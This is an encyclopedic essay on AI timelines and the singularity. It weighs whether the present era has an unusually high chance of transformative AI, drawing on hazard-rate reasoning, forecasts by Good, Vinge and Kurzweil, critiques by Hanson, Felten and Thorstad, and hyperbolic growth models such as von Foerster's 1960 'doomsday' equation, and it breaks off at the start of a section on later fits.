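# Is the Present Era Special for the Timing of Transformative AI and a Technological Singularity?

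## What it would mean for this era to be special

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes so fast that people can no longer forecast it from past trends. The term goes back to a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague about ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Many writers since then have expected such a point, or at least an AI-driven change as large as the Industrial Revolution, within the twenty-first century. Some now think it has begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is the text of a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok.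 Clark thinks it evident that the early stages are under way. A month later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders speak of a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

If transformative AI arrives within the lifetime of people now alive and changes the world as much as farming did, the present is an unusual time in history. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. Critics object that people in every age have thought their own time special, that the change could as easily have come earlier, or that it is no more likely now than at any other time. These objections attack different claims, so refuting one does not refute the others.

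### Singularity, intelligence explosion, AGI and transformative AI

"Singularity" is the loosest of the terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) that people use it to mean at least three things. *Verticality* is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom was commenting on an essay by Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularized the word and who seemed to believe in all three. He asked whether, if machines surpassed people and technology raced ahead but the results were foreseeable, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He called this a purely verbal question,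 but the distinction still matters for timing because the three could happen at different times.

Bostrom's example of a split was a world with mature nanotechnology, which could manufacture nearly anything, but without superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by today's standards, but complex machines would still pose huge design problems, and he expected no singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, described how machines could overtake people without any acceleration. If human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly from a very low start, Y(t) = a + bt, machines eventually pass the human level. Observers may still perceive a sudden jump, because they hardly notice differences between machines far below their own level.

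Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One, nearly the reverse of the popular picture, is an inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge explains that he chose the word by analogy with a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there has to become infinite. Proof that technology cannot grow to infinity would therefore refute almost nobody's view.

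Unpredictability is the hardest of Bostrom's three elements to use. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had already noted that it makes the singularity relative to the observer. The singularity would not occur for anyone who could make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however explosive the change. In the 1998 comment he added that if nothing beyond the point could be known, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, made the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. A claim about when the singularity will happen can assume little more unpredictability than the failure of ordinary trend lines.

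The intelligence explosion is a mechanism that might produce such a point. The statistician I. J. Good gave this name to a self-reinforcing rise in intelligence that would start once machines could design better machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a level of ability. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) defines it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The cost limit matters because it excludes systems that would change little, such as a program that matched a good engineer at a thousand times her salary.

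Transformative AI is a matter of effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added three more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably suffice:

- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
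- AI could do, at human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages.
- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky meant the term "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI. Systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if they were poor at much else that people do.

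Transformative AI can also be defined by a growth rate instead of a historical comparison. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the researcher Ajeya Cotra takes it to be AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 30% a year the economy would double in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3%. This is a higher standard than "transformative" suggests in ordinary business use. Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Karnofsky wrote, found that most newcomers misread the definition, partly because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the same distinction. AI was by then changing how companies work and giving governments new means of surveillance, but these effects still fell far short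 of Karnofsky's standard.

### Three senses of "special"

Below, "the transition" means the arrival of transformative AI or of a singularity, wherever the difference between them does not matter. Someone who calls this era special for the transition may mean that the transition is more likely per year now than in earlier or later periods, or only that it happens to fall in this period. They may also mean that people alive now can do more to shape the long-run future than people at other times. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested this in a passage that is the starting point for *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020).

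The main question is the chance of the transition per year, because that is what a forecast has to estimate. This is easy to confuse with whether the transition happens in this era. Suppose a town holds a weekly lottery with the same odds every week, and someone first wins the jackpot in week 212. Everyone will remember week 212, but the odds that week were the same as in week 40. Similarly, if the chance of the transition were 0.5% every year and it came in 2040, historians would write a great deal about the 2040s, even though nothing about that decade had raised the odds.

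A period can also have unusually high odds of a transition without one occurring. If the chance were 1% a year in this century and 0.1% a year before and after, this century would be special by any reasonable standard, but there would still be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it ended without a transition.

Influence can diverge from both. In MacAskill's earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, one time is more influential than another if an altruist who cares about the long-run future would rather give an extra unit of resources to a like-minded person living at the first time than to one living at the second. The resources must be for direct use, not investment. By this definition, a generation that wrote a lasting world constitution could easily be more influential than others, even with no advanced AI in prospect. People living through the transition could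 have little influence if competition and physics fixed the outcome whatever anyone did. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) argues that the definition contains unresolved ambiguities, but on any reading of it, influence is distinct from the chance per year.

If Clark was right in what he told the bankers, the transition falls in this period. That would not show that an observer in 1900 or 1990 would have had good grounds to single this period out in advance.

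### "Equally likely at any time"

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For example, few people die at 101 because few live that long, but the hazard rate of death at that age is very high. In the sense that matters most here, a period is special if the hazard rate of the transition is well above its level in earlier and later periods.

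People who deny that this era is special often say that the transition is "equally likely at any time". The phrase has two meanings, which lead to very different forecasts. One is that the hazard rate is constant. At 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through a century without the transition is 0.995^100, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that it happens in the first century. The chance that it happens in the second century is 39% of the remaining 61%, or 24%, and for the third it is 14%.

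The phrase may instead mean that the date is uniformly distributed, so that each of the next ten centuries, say, has 10% of the probability. The hazard then has to rise, because if nine centuries pass without the event, it is certain to happen in the tenth.

| Century | Share of the total, constant 0.5% a year | Chance in that century if not before, constant 0.5% a year | Share of the total, uniform over ten centuries | Chance in that century if not before, uniform |
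|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 39% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 24% | 39% | 10% | 11% |
| 3rd | 14% | 39% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 5th | 5% | 39% | 10% | 17% |
| 10th | 0.4% | 39% | 10% | 100% |

With a constant hazard, the coming century is the most likely single century for the transition only because it comes first. People who reach the second century without a transition face the same 39% chance over their own next hundred years, so each generation can correctly say that the next hundred years are the most likely hundred. Assigning a high probability to this century therefore doesn't necessarily imply that the period is special, because the probability could come from a steady hazard that was never low.

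In the uniform version, the hazard rises from 0.1% in the first year to 1% when a hundred years remain. This rise comes only from assuming that the event must happen before year 1,000, so it is an artefact unless there is an argument for that deadline.

The hazard could also be constant but unknown, a case between a known hazard and a fixed deadline. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to Davidson's forecasting model, describes each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown probability of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is slight evidence that this probability is low, so the estimated hazard falls even though the underlying probability stays the same.

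### Where the starting figure comes from

Judging whether the present hazard is high requires some idea of what would be normal. Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. Of the last 100 trains on the line, 10 ran late, so she might start at 10%. But snow is forecast, and trains ran late on 12 of the last 20 snowy mornings, which would suggest starting at 60%. Her starting figure is a prior, the probability she gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence. Whichever prior she chooses, she will adjust it when she reads the departure board. The set of trains she counts is her reference class. Tomorrow's train belongs to both classes, and the statistics alone do not determine which one she should use.

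Davidson sets up the same exercise for AGI. He imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956, the conventional birth year of AI research, and learns each year only how much labour and computing the field has used and that AGI has not arrived. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date. Davidson treats the answers as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Hazard rates in this debate are also degrees of belief, so a person with the information available in 1956 and a person with the information available in 2026 can assign different hazards to 2030 without either being mistaken.

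Estimates based on the historical record depend heavily on the reference class. Karnofsky counts two transitions of the relevant size in the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. Two events in 10,000 years imply a 0.02% chance per year, or about 2% per century, while one in 300 years implies 0.33% per year, or about 28% per century. Both windows overstate the rate because each starts roughly when a revolution began. Over our species' 300,000-year history, two events imply a chance of less than 0.001% per year.

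Davidson's growth report gives Cotra's estimate, from around 2020, as roughly an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. At a constant rate over eighty years, that implies a hazard of about 2% a year, which is a hundred times the rate since the start of farming but only six times the rate since the start of industry. Davidson grants that such probabilities are intuitively high for an "extraordinary claim", but how extraordinary the claim is depends a good deal on which ancestors we include in the comparison.

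Anyone who argues that the present is special because its hazard is that far above the historical rate has to explain why the hazard was lower before and why it should not be just as high, or higher, in the centuries to come. If the chance is 2% a year now, some obstacle must have held it down in 1700, in 1900 and perhaps in 1990, and that obstacle must since have gone. The lack of computers explains 1700, but 1990 is harder to explain. Nor does the removal of one obstacle show that it was the last, and a hazard that has risen since 1700 might stay small until 2300 and peak then.

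## Early arguments that a singularity was near

Most early writers who expected a singularity soon thought that weak computer hardware was the obstacle and that steady progress in chips would soon remove it. They explained why change would become very fast once machines reached some level of ability, and they assumed a time when machines would reach it. Their predicted dates depended on that assumption, which they usually discussed much less than the explanation.

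### Where the dates came from

In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) reported the remark by von Neumann that gave the singularity its name, without mentioning intelligent machines. Just before the remark, he quotes von Neumann's worry that "the present curiosities in science may cease". Von Neumann had evidently considered both that progress might speed up uncontrollably and that it might stop, but Ulam gives no year for either outcome.

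The idea of machines that improve machines developed separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds an early form of the idea in lectures von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann said that a machine below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that level can build more complex ones, and the process can become explosive. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon overtake people. Good's first version, from 1959, begins "Once a machine is designed that is good enough". All of these statements are conditional, and they would be equally true whether the first such machine came in 1980 or in 2500.

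Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good also made a separate engineering judgment that such a machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it would need to do a great many things in parallel even if its parts ran a million times faster than the brain's. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still referred to an argument that put the machine within a few decades. No such machine had been built by the end of the century,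 which counts against Good's estimate of how hard the first one would be to build, but hardly against his view of what would happen afterwards.

In an essay from the 1990s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the hardware trend until computers matched human brains, around 2035. He then supposed that these computers would take over the work of making computers faster. They would double their speed in two years, double it again in one year because they now thought twice as fast, then again in six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so computing power would become infinite in 2039. This date depends mostly on the hardware trend, since self-improvement accounts for only the last four years of a wait of about forty. If computers matched brains in 2135 instead, the same mechanism would give 2139. Yudkowsky later said he had meant this as an illustration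 of positive feedback and not as a technical argument.

Vinge (1993) stated his premise more openly in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. "Based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore added dates so that his forecast could not be repeatedly postponed, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

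Predicting a date from a hardware trend also requires knowing how much hardware is enough. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop at which participants disagreed about how far the largest computers fell short of a human brain. Some put the gap at a factor of a thousand or less. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or 2002 to 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's range. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand takes 15 years and closing one of ten billion takes 50. The date of hardware parity therefore ranges from 2007 to 2042, without allowing any time to write the software. Vinge thought that with the larger gap there might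 never be a singularity, because engineers would fail to automate chip design and the hardware trend would level off first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the most exact dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that each technology provides tools for making the next, so progress accelerates. This "law of accelerating returns" does not give a date, so Kurzweil got his dates by extending a graph of how much computing a thousand dollars buys past his estimate of the brain's capacity, about 10^16 operations a second. Allowing time for software development, he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges could not tell its conversation from a person's.

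Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he calculated that the computers built in a single year would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains. This date depended on how large a change he thought counted as a singularity. By the same calculation, a year's output of computers would match all human brains in the early 2030s, so using that threshold would have given a date more than ten years earlier.

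### The 1998 exchange on Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from a group of scientists and futurists, and edited the discussion that followed. His own comment disputed the idea that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose an engineer tries to make herself 1% smarter, then repeats the process. If the task stays equally hard, each improvement comes sooner than the last and her intelligence explodes. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, because the design problems were also getting harder.

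Hanson also doubted that smarter machines would make the economy grow faster for long. Quicker thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but need not raise the growth rate afterwards. He allowed that growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger, in which case smarter machines would help by making it bigger. But such gains have contributed to growth for thousands of years without causing an explosion, so he saw no reason to expect growth to accelerate faster than it has historically. He added that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that growth rates hardly changed in the twentieth century while computers became vastly faster.

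The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers had so far been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Suppose all human brains together count as 100 units and all computers as 1, and computers double every two years. Over the first two years the total rises from 101 to 102, or 1%. After fourteen years computers count as 128 units, and the next doubling raises the total from 228 to 356, or 56%. Computers improve at the same rate throughout, but someone looking only at the total would notice little until late in the process. This is the best argument in the exchange that one period is special, because computers can overtake brains in total power only once.

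Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered and it kept growing at its current rate, output might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year, well above the 20 to 30% that Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. The growth Hanson described would therefore count as a transition in the sense used here. His underlying disagreement with Finney was about whether problem-solving ability grows in proportion to computing power.

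The philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that much would follow quickly. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and institutions. He also noted that the world already contained billions of human-level intelligences, and that human scientists had not yet made anything smarter. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, and wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This is an objection to what Bostrom called verticality, but it does not count against the present being special, since a surge lasting thirty years would make those years very unusual.

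In his replies, Vinge committed himself only to the claims that progress would become harder to understand and that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. He still expected a very fast transition, mainly by analogy. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the world, and machines would run such tests faster still. But he also imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why none of this had happened. He thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Even if hardware power doubled at regular intervals, software would then improve by the same small amount each time. In notes added in 2003 and reprinted in Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, he called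 the difficulty of organizing complex software the strongest argument against a singularity, though he still thought the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable.

Vinge suggested a way to tell in advance which future was coming. If programmers went on writing large systems as exact, predictable instructions, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, a singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described by comparing them to animals. The neural networks behind today's AI are close to what he had in mind, because they learn from data instead of following programmers' rules, so this sign has pointed towards a singularity.

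In 1998 Vinge was less sure of a singularity than his reputation suggested. When he ranked the possible outcomes, he put a very fast transition first and no singularity second. Hanson complained that Vinge kept his dramatic opinions about timing out of his concept of a singularity and would not defend them. The complaint was fair, since the discussion produced many arguments about what superhuman machines would do but hardly any about why they would arrive by 2030.

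### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil's graphs are persuasive partly because the line stays nearly flat for a long time, then bends near the present and rises almost vertically. An exponential curve has no real bend, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, its size after t years is 2^(t/2), and s years later it is 2^((t+s)/2) = 2^(s/2) × 2^(t/2). Moving s years along the curve therefore has the same effect as changing the scale of the vertical axis. In any year, the quantity has grown about a thousandfold over the previous twenty years, and half of its size was added in the last two. Someone who drew the graph in 1970 would have seen a bend near 1970 and an almost vertical rise soon after.

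The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to Kurzweil in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. A reader, Kevin Kenny, raised it again in a comment on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kenny noted that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. He also wrote that many natural processes that look exponential are really S-shaped, and that the turn in such a curve is very hard to predict until it is about to happen.

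Kurzweil can reply that his dates do not depend on the bend. If a stove heats a pan of water by one degree a minute, no moment on the temperature graph looks special, but the water still boils at 100 degrees. Similarly, a smooth exponential can cross a level that matters, such as the computing power of a brain. When growth is fast, mistakes about that level change the crossing date fairly little. With a doubling time of eighteen months, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand makes the date wrong by only 15 years. Kurzweil also believed that the growth rate of computing was itself rising, and such a curve does not look the same from every point. Felten doubted that much in the world grows faster than exponentially, though the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run.

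This reply answers Kelly's objection, but it depends entirely on the level of computing power at which the change is supposed to happen. We know that water boils at 100 degrees, but Kurzweil had to assume that machines with as much computing power as a brain would soon match its abilities, and that the trend would last until machines had that much power. A graph of the price of computing cannot show that either assumption is true.

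Kurzweil's other main graph has a worse problem, because its pattern may only reflect how people remember history. It plots milestones such as the origin of life, the first tools, writing, printing and the computer, and the gaps between them shrink towards the present. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented a similar history in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), in which each interval was about half as long as the one before and the series converged around 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might arise because people give about as much space in memory to the last few decades as to whole millennia in the distant past.

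An editor might pick three milestones from the last ten years, three from between ten and a hundred years ago, three from between a hundred and a thousand years ago, and so on. The gaps between milestones would then shrink tenfold from each period to the next, and the list would converge on the year in which the editor was writing, whether that was 1900 or today, and whatever had actually happened. Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists by different people and that they showed the same trend. This answers the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, but not Schmidhuber's suspicion, because people with the same habits of memory will produce lists with the same bias.

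Alexander Chislenko, a contributor to the 1998 discussion, thought that people also choose the wrong quantities to watch. Forecasters first worried about the population explosion, until population growth slowed. They then plotted energy use, until that slowed too, and next looked to expansion into space. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. Chislenko suggested that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, and that all earlier history then looks like preparation for it. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

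Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was different, because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. There was no comparable reason to expect that from a larger population or greater energy use. His answer is reasonable, and it again depends on how much ability improves with extra computing power.

### Diminishing returns

In his second CITP post, Felten thought that self-improving machines might not produce an intelligence explosion. He used the example of chess, where players have Elo ratings, defined so that a player with a 100-point rating lead can expect to score 64% of the game points. For over thirty years, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly, by about 50 points a year. If machine design works the same way, a machine's rate of self-improvement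 might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T would then grow like T log T, which is hardly faster than linear growth.

Good's argument does not exclude this. The table below compares four ways the absolute rate of improvement in machine intelligence, I, could depend on the level already reached. In each case, machine intelligence initially grows at 10% a year.

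| Rate of improvement | Time until intelligence has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Proportional to I² | 10 years |
| Proportional to I (exponential growth) | 69 years |
| Proportional to √I | 612 years |
| Constant | 9,990 years |

In every row, machines keep designing better machines, as Good said they would, but only the top row looks like an explosion. In the bottom row, the process takes about as long as the time since farming began. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that conclusion depends on a further premise about returns.

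Some readers objected that Elo, the scale used in the chess example, is compressed. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that one can always turn a straight line into an exponential by changing the measure. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every eight years. Felten still regarded Elo as the natural measure, because chess officials had long used it to divide human players into classes of equal width. That is a weak reason to use it in judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely, which depends on how much a better machine speeds up the design of the next one. Chess ratings don't measure this, since chess programs don't design their successors. Felten said that we cannot know whether machine design is like chess, though his knowledge of the theory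 of computation made him think the similarity plausible.

He also pointed out that chess has a ceiling. A perfect player would have a rating of around 3,600, according to research by the computer scientist Ken Regan, and in early 2018 Felten put the best program at perhaps 3,500. The best human players are rated below 2,900, so linear progress towards a fixed limit was enough to take machines far beyond every human. Machine design may have a ceiling too. Diminishing returns may therefore rule out an explosion, but they don't rule out superhuman machines or show when to expect them.

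Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the fullest case against explosive growth. David Thorstad, a philosopher, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. His target is the further claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

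- Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be cut to nothing and the rest cannot be cut at all, the program becomes only ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
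- Intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

For the last of these points, Thorstad relied on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially. The research group METR has since published one, based on how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI models can complete. This task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. As with Elo, though, the choice of scale matters, since the logarithm of task length grew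 linearly.

Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that any percentage gain in a machine's intelligence would bring at least as large a percentage gain in its ability to design machines. His main evidence was how much Turing achieved with a modest advantage over other people. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what happens later. Bostrom inferred from Moore's law that intelligence becomes easier to increase as it rises, but he assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant, when the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

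Defenders of an explosion have a good reply even if they accept that figure. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth, including Davidson's, already allow for ideas getting harder to find. In such models, explosive growth depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years made chips about three million times better, while the effort needed to keep up the pace rose eighteenfold, or about 1.6 times for each tenfold improvement. Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Chips that are ten times better can run ten times as many copies of the same system, so research effort rises tenfold when 1.6 times would have been enough, and progress speeds up. This argument doesn't require any single copy to become more intelligent, so it holds even if intelligence lags behind computing power.

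Michael Morehouse, a reader of Felten's third post, had made a similar suggestion. He asked why it would not be explosive if machines stopped "growing up" and started "growing out". Felten replied that nobody wants an unlimited supply of near-perfect chess players. He was right about that, but companies and governments would want an unlimited supply of good researchers.

Thorstad's point about slow steps is the best answer to this. The calculation assumes that progress is limited by a shortage of researchers, but ten times as many researchers will not get ten times as much done if they have to share the same laboratories and wait for the same factories. How much this matters depends on the share of the work that cannot be sped up. If that share were a tenth, research could never go more than ten times faster, which would rule out the kind of explosion Good described. At that limit, though,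 a century of technical progress would still take only a decade.

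## What the long record of economic growth implies about a date

Vinge and Kurzweil got their dates from computer hardware. Other forecasters have looked for a date in the growth of the world's population and output over thousands of years. This method doesn't require estimating how much computing a brain does, and people could have used it before computers existed. It works only if growth has sped up in a particular way for most of history and keeps doing so.

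### Why a hyperbola has an end date

When a quantity Y grows exponentially, it increases by the same percentage every year, however large it gets: dY/dt = aY. When it grows hyperbolically, the percentage rises with size:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B), where B is greater than zero.

The growth rate is now aY^B, so if B is 1, an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. To solve the equation, divide both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrate. The result is

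1/Y^B = 1/Y₀^B − aBt,

where Y₀ is the size at the start. The right-hand side falls along a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at t = 1/(aBY₀^B). At that moment 1/Y^B is zero, which means that Y is infinite. If B is zero, growth is exponential and there is no such moment.

Because aY₀^B is the initial growth rate, the number of years until Y becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and that rate. If B is 1 and a population is growing at 2% a year, the model reaches infinity in 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50. At the same initial growth rate, a smaller B makes the date later. The research group AI Impacts estimated in *Historical economic growth trends* that each doubling of the world economy multiplied its yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B of 0.5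 to 0.75. With a B of 0.5, an economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinity in 200 years.

An exponential curve looks the same from every point, so the bend in Kurzweil's graphs is no evidence about the date. On a hyperbola, the growth rate depends on how many years are left before the curve ends. If B is 1 and the curve ends in 2027, growth is 0.31% a year in 1700 and 1.5% in 1960. An observer in 1700 would calculate that 327 years were left, an observer in 1960 would calculate 67, and both would arrive at 2027. If history had followed such a curve, people could have identified the present era as special centuries in advance, and the objection that every age thinks itself special would fail.

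### People and ideas

In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation of why growth might rise with size. Each person has some small chance of finding a useful idea, so twice as many people find twice as many ideas. Everyone can benefit from all of them, because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. If P is the population, technology improves at a rate of cP a year, where c is a constant.

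The other part is that, until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence. When farming improved, more children survived, and the larger population brought income per person back down. A 1% improvement in technology therefore eventually supported k% more people, for some fixed k. Population then grows at a rate of kcP, so dP/dt = kcP², which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Other assumptions about how ideas build on earlier ideas change B but usually leave it above zero.

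Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on a growth curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This ranking supports the idea that larger populations innovate more, but four or five regions are too few to determine the value of B, on which any date depends.

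### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to work out the date came before Kremer's theory. In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They reasoned that members of most species compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might do better than a smaller one. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

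N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that B is about 1 as well. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, and that the article itself gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

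The formula is easy to check against what happened.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

For three decades after 1960, the formula's population estimates were, if anything, slightly too low. They overtook the actual population around 1993, the year the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to lose accuracy. For the start of 2026, it gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual number.

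Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970 and then fell, whereas on a hyperbola it must keep rising. Yet a forecaster in 1990 could still have pointed to thirty years of successful predictions. A large population changes slowly, so the total stayed near the curve for more than twenty years after the process behind the curve had stopped. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a hyperbola still holds, because a failure appears much later in the total.

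Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but less fair to the article, since von Foerster expected some limit to take effect and did not believe in the doomsday himself, as Rocha (2026) notes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. He and his colleagues proposed a social "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which they calculated would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate today is roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, although no government designed the change as a whole.

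The 1960 article also claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population figures of their own time. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960* says much the same of an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods and a graph of economic growth. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had an estimate of world population. The early points on these graphs are modern reconstructions, so how well they fit the curve depends on how well modern scholars guessed.

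### Later fits

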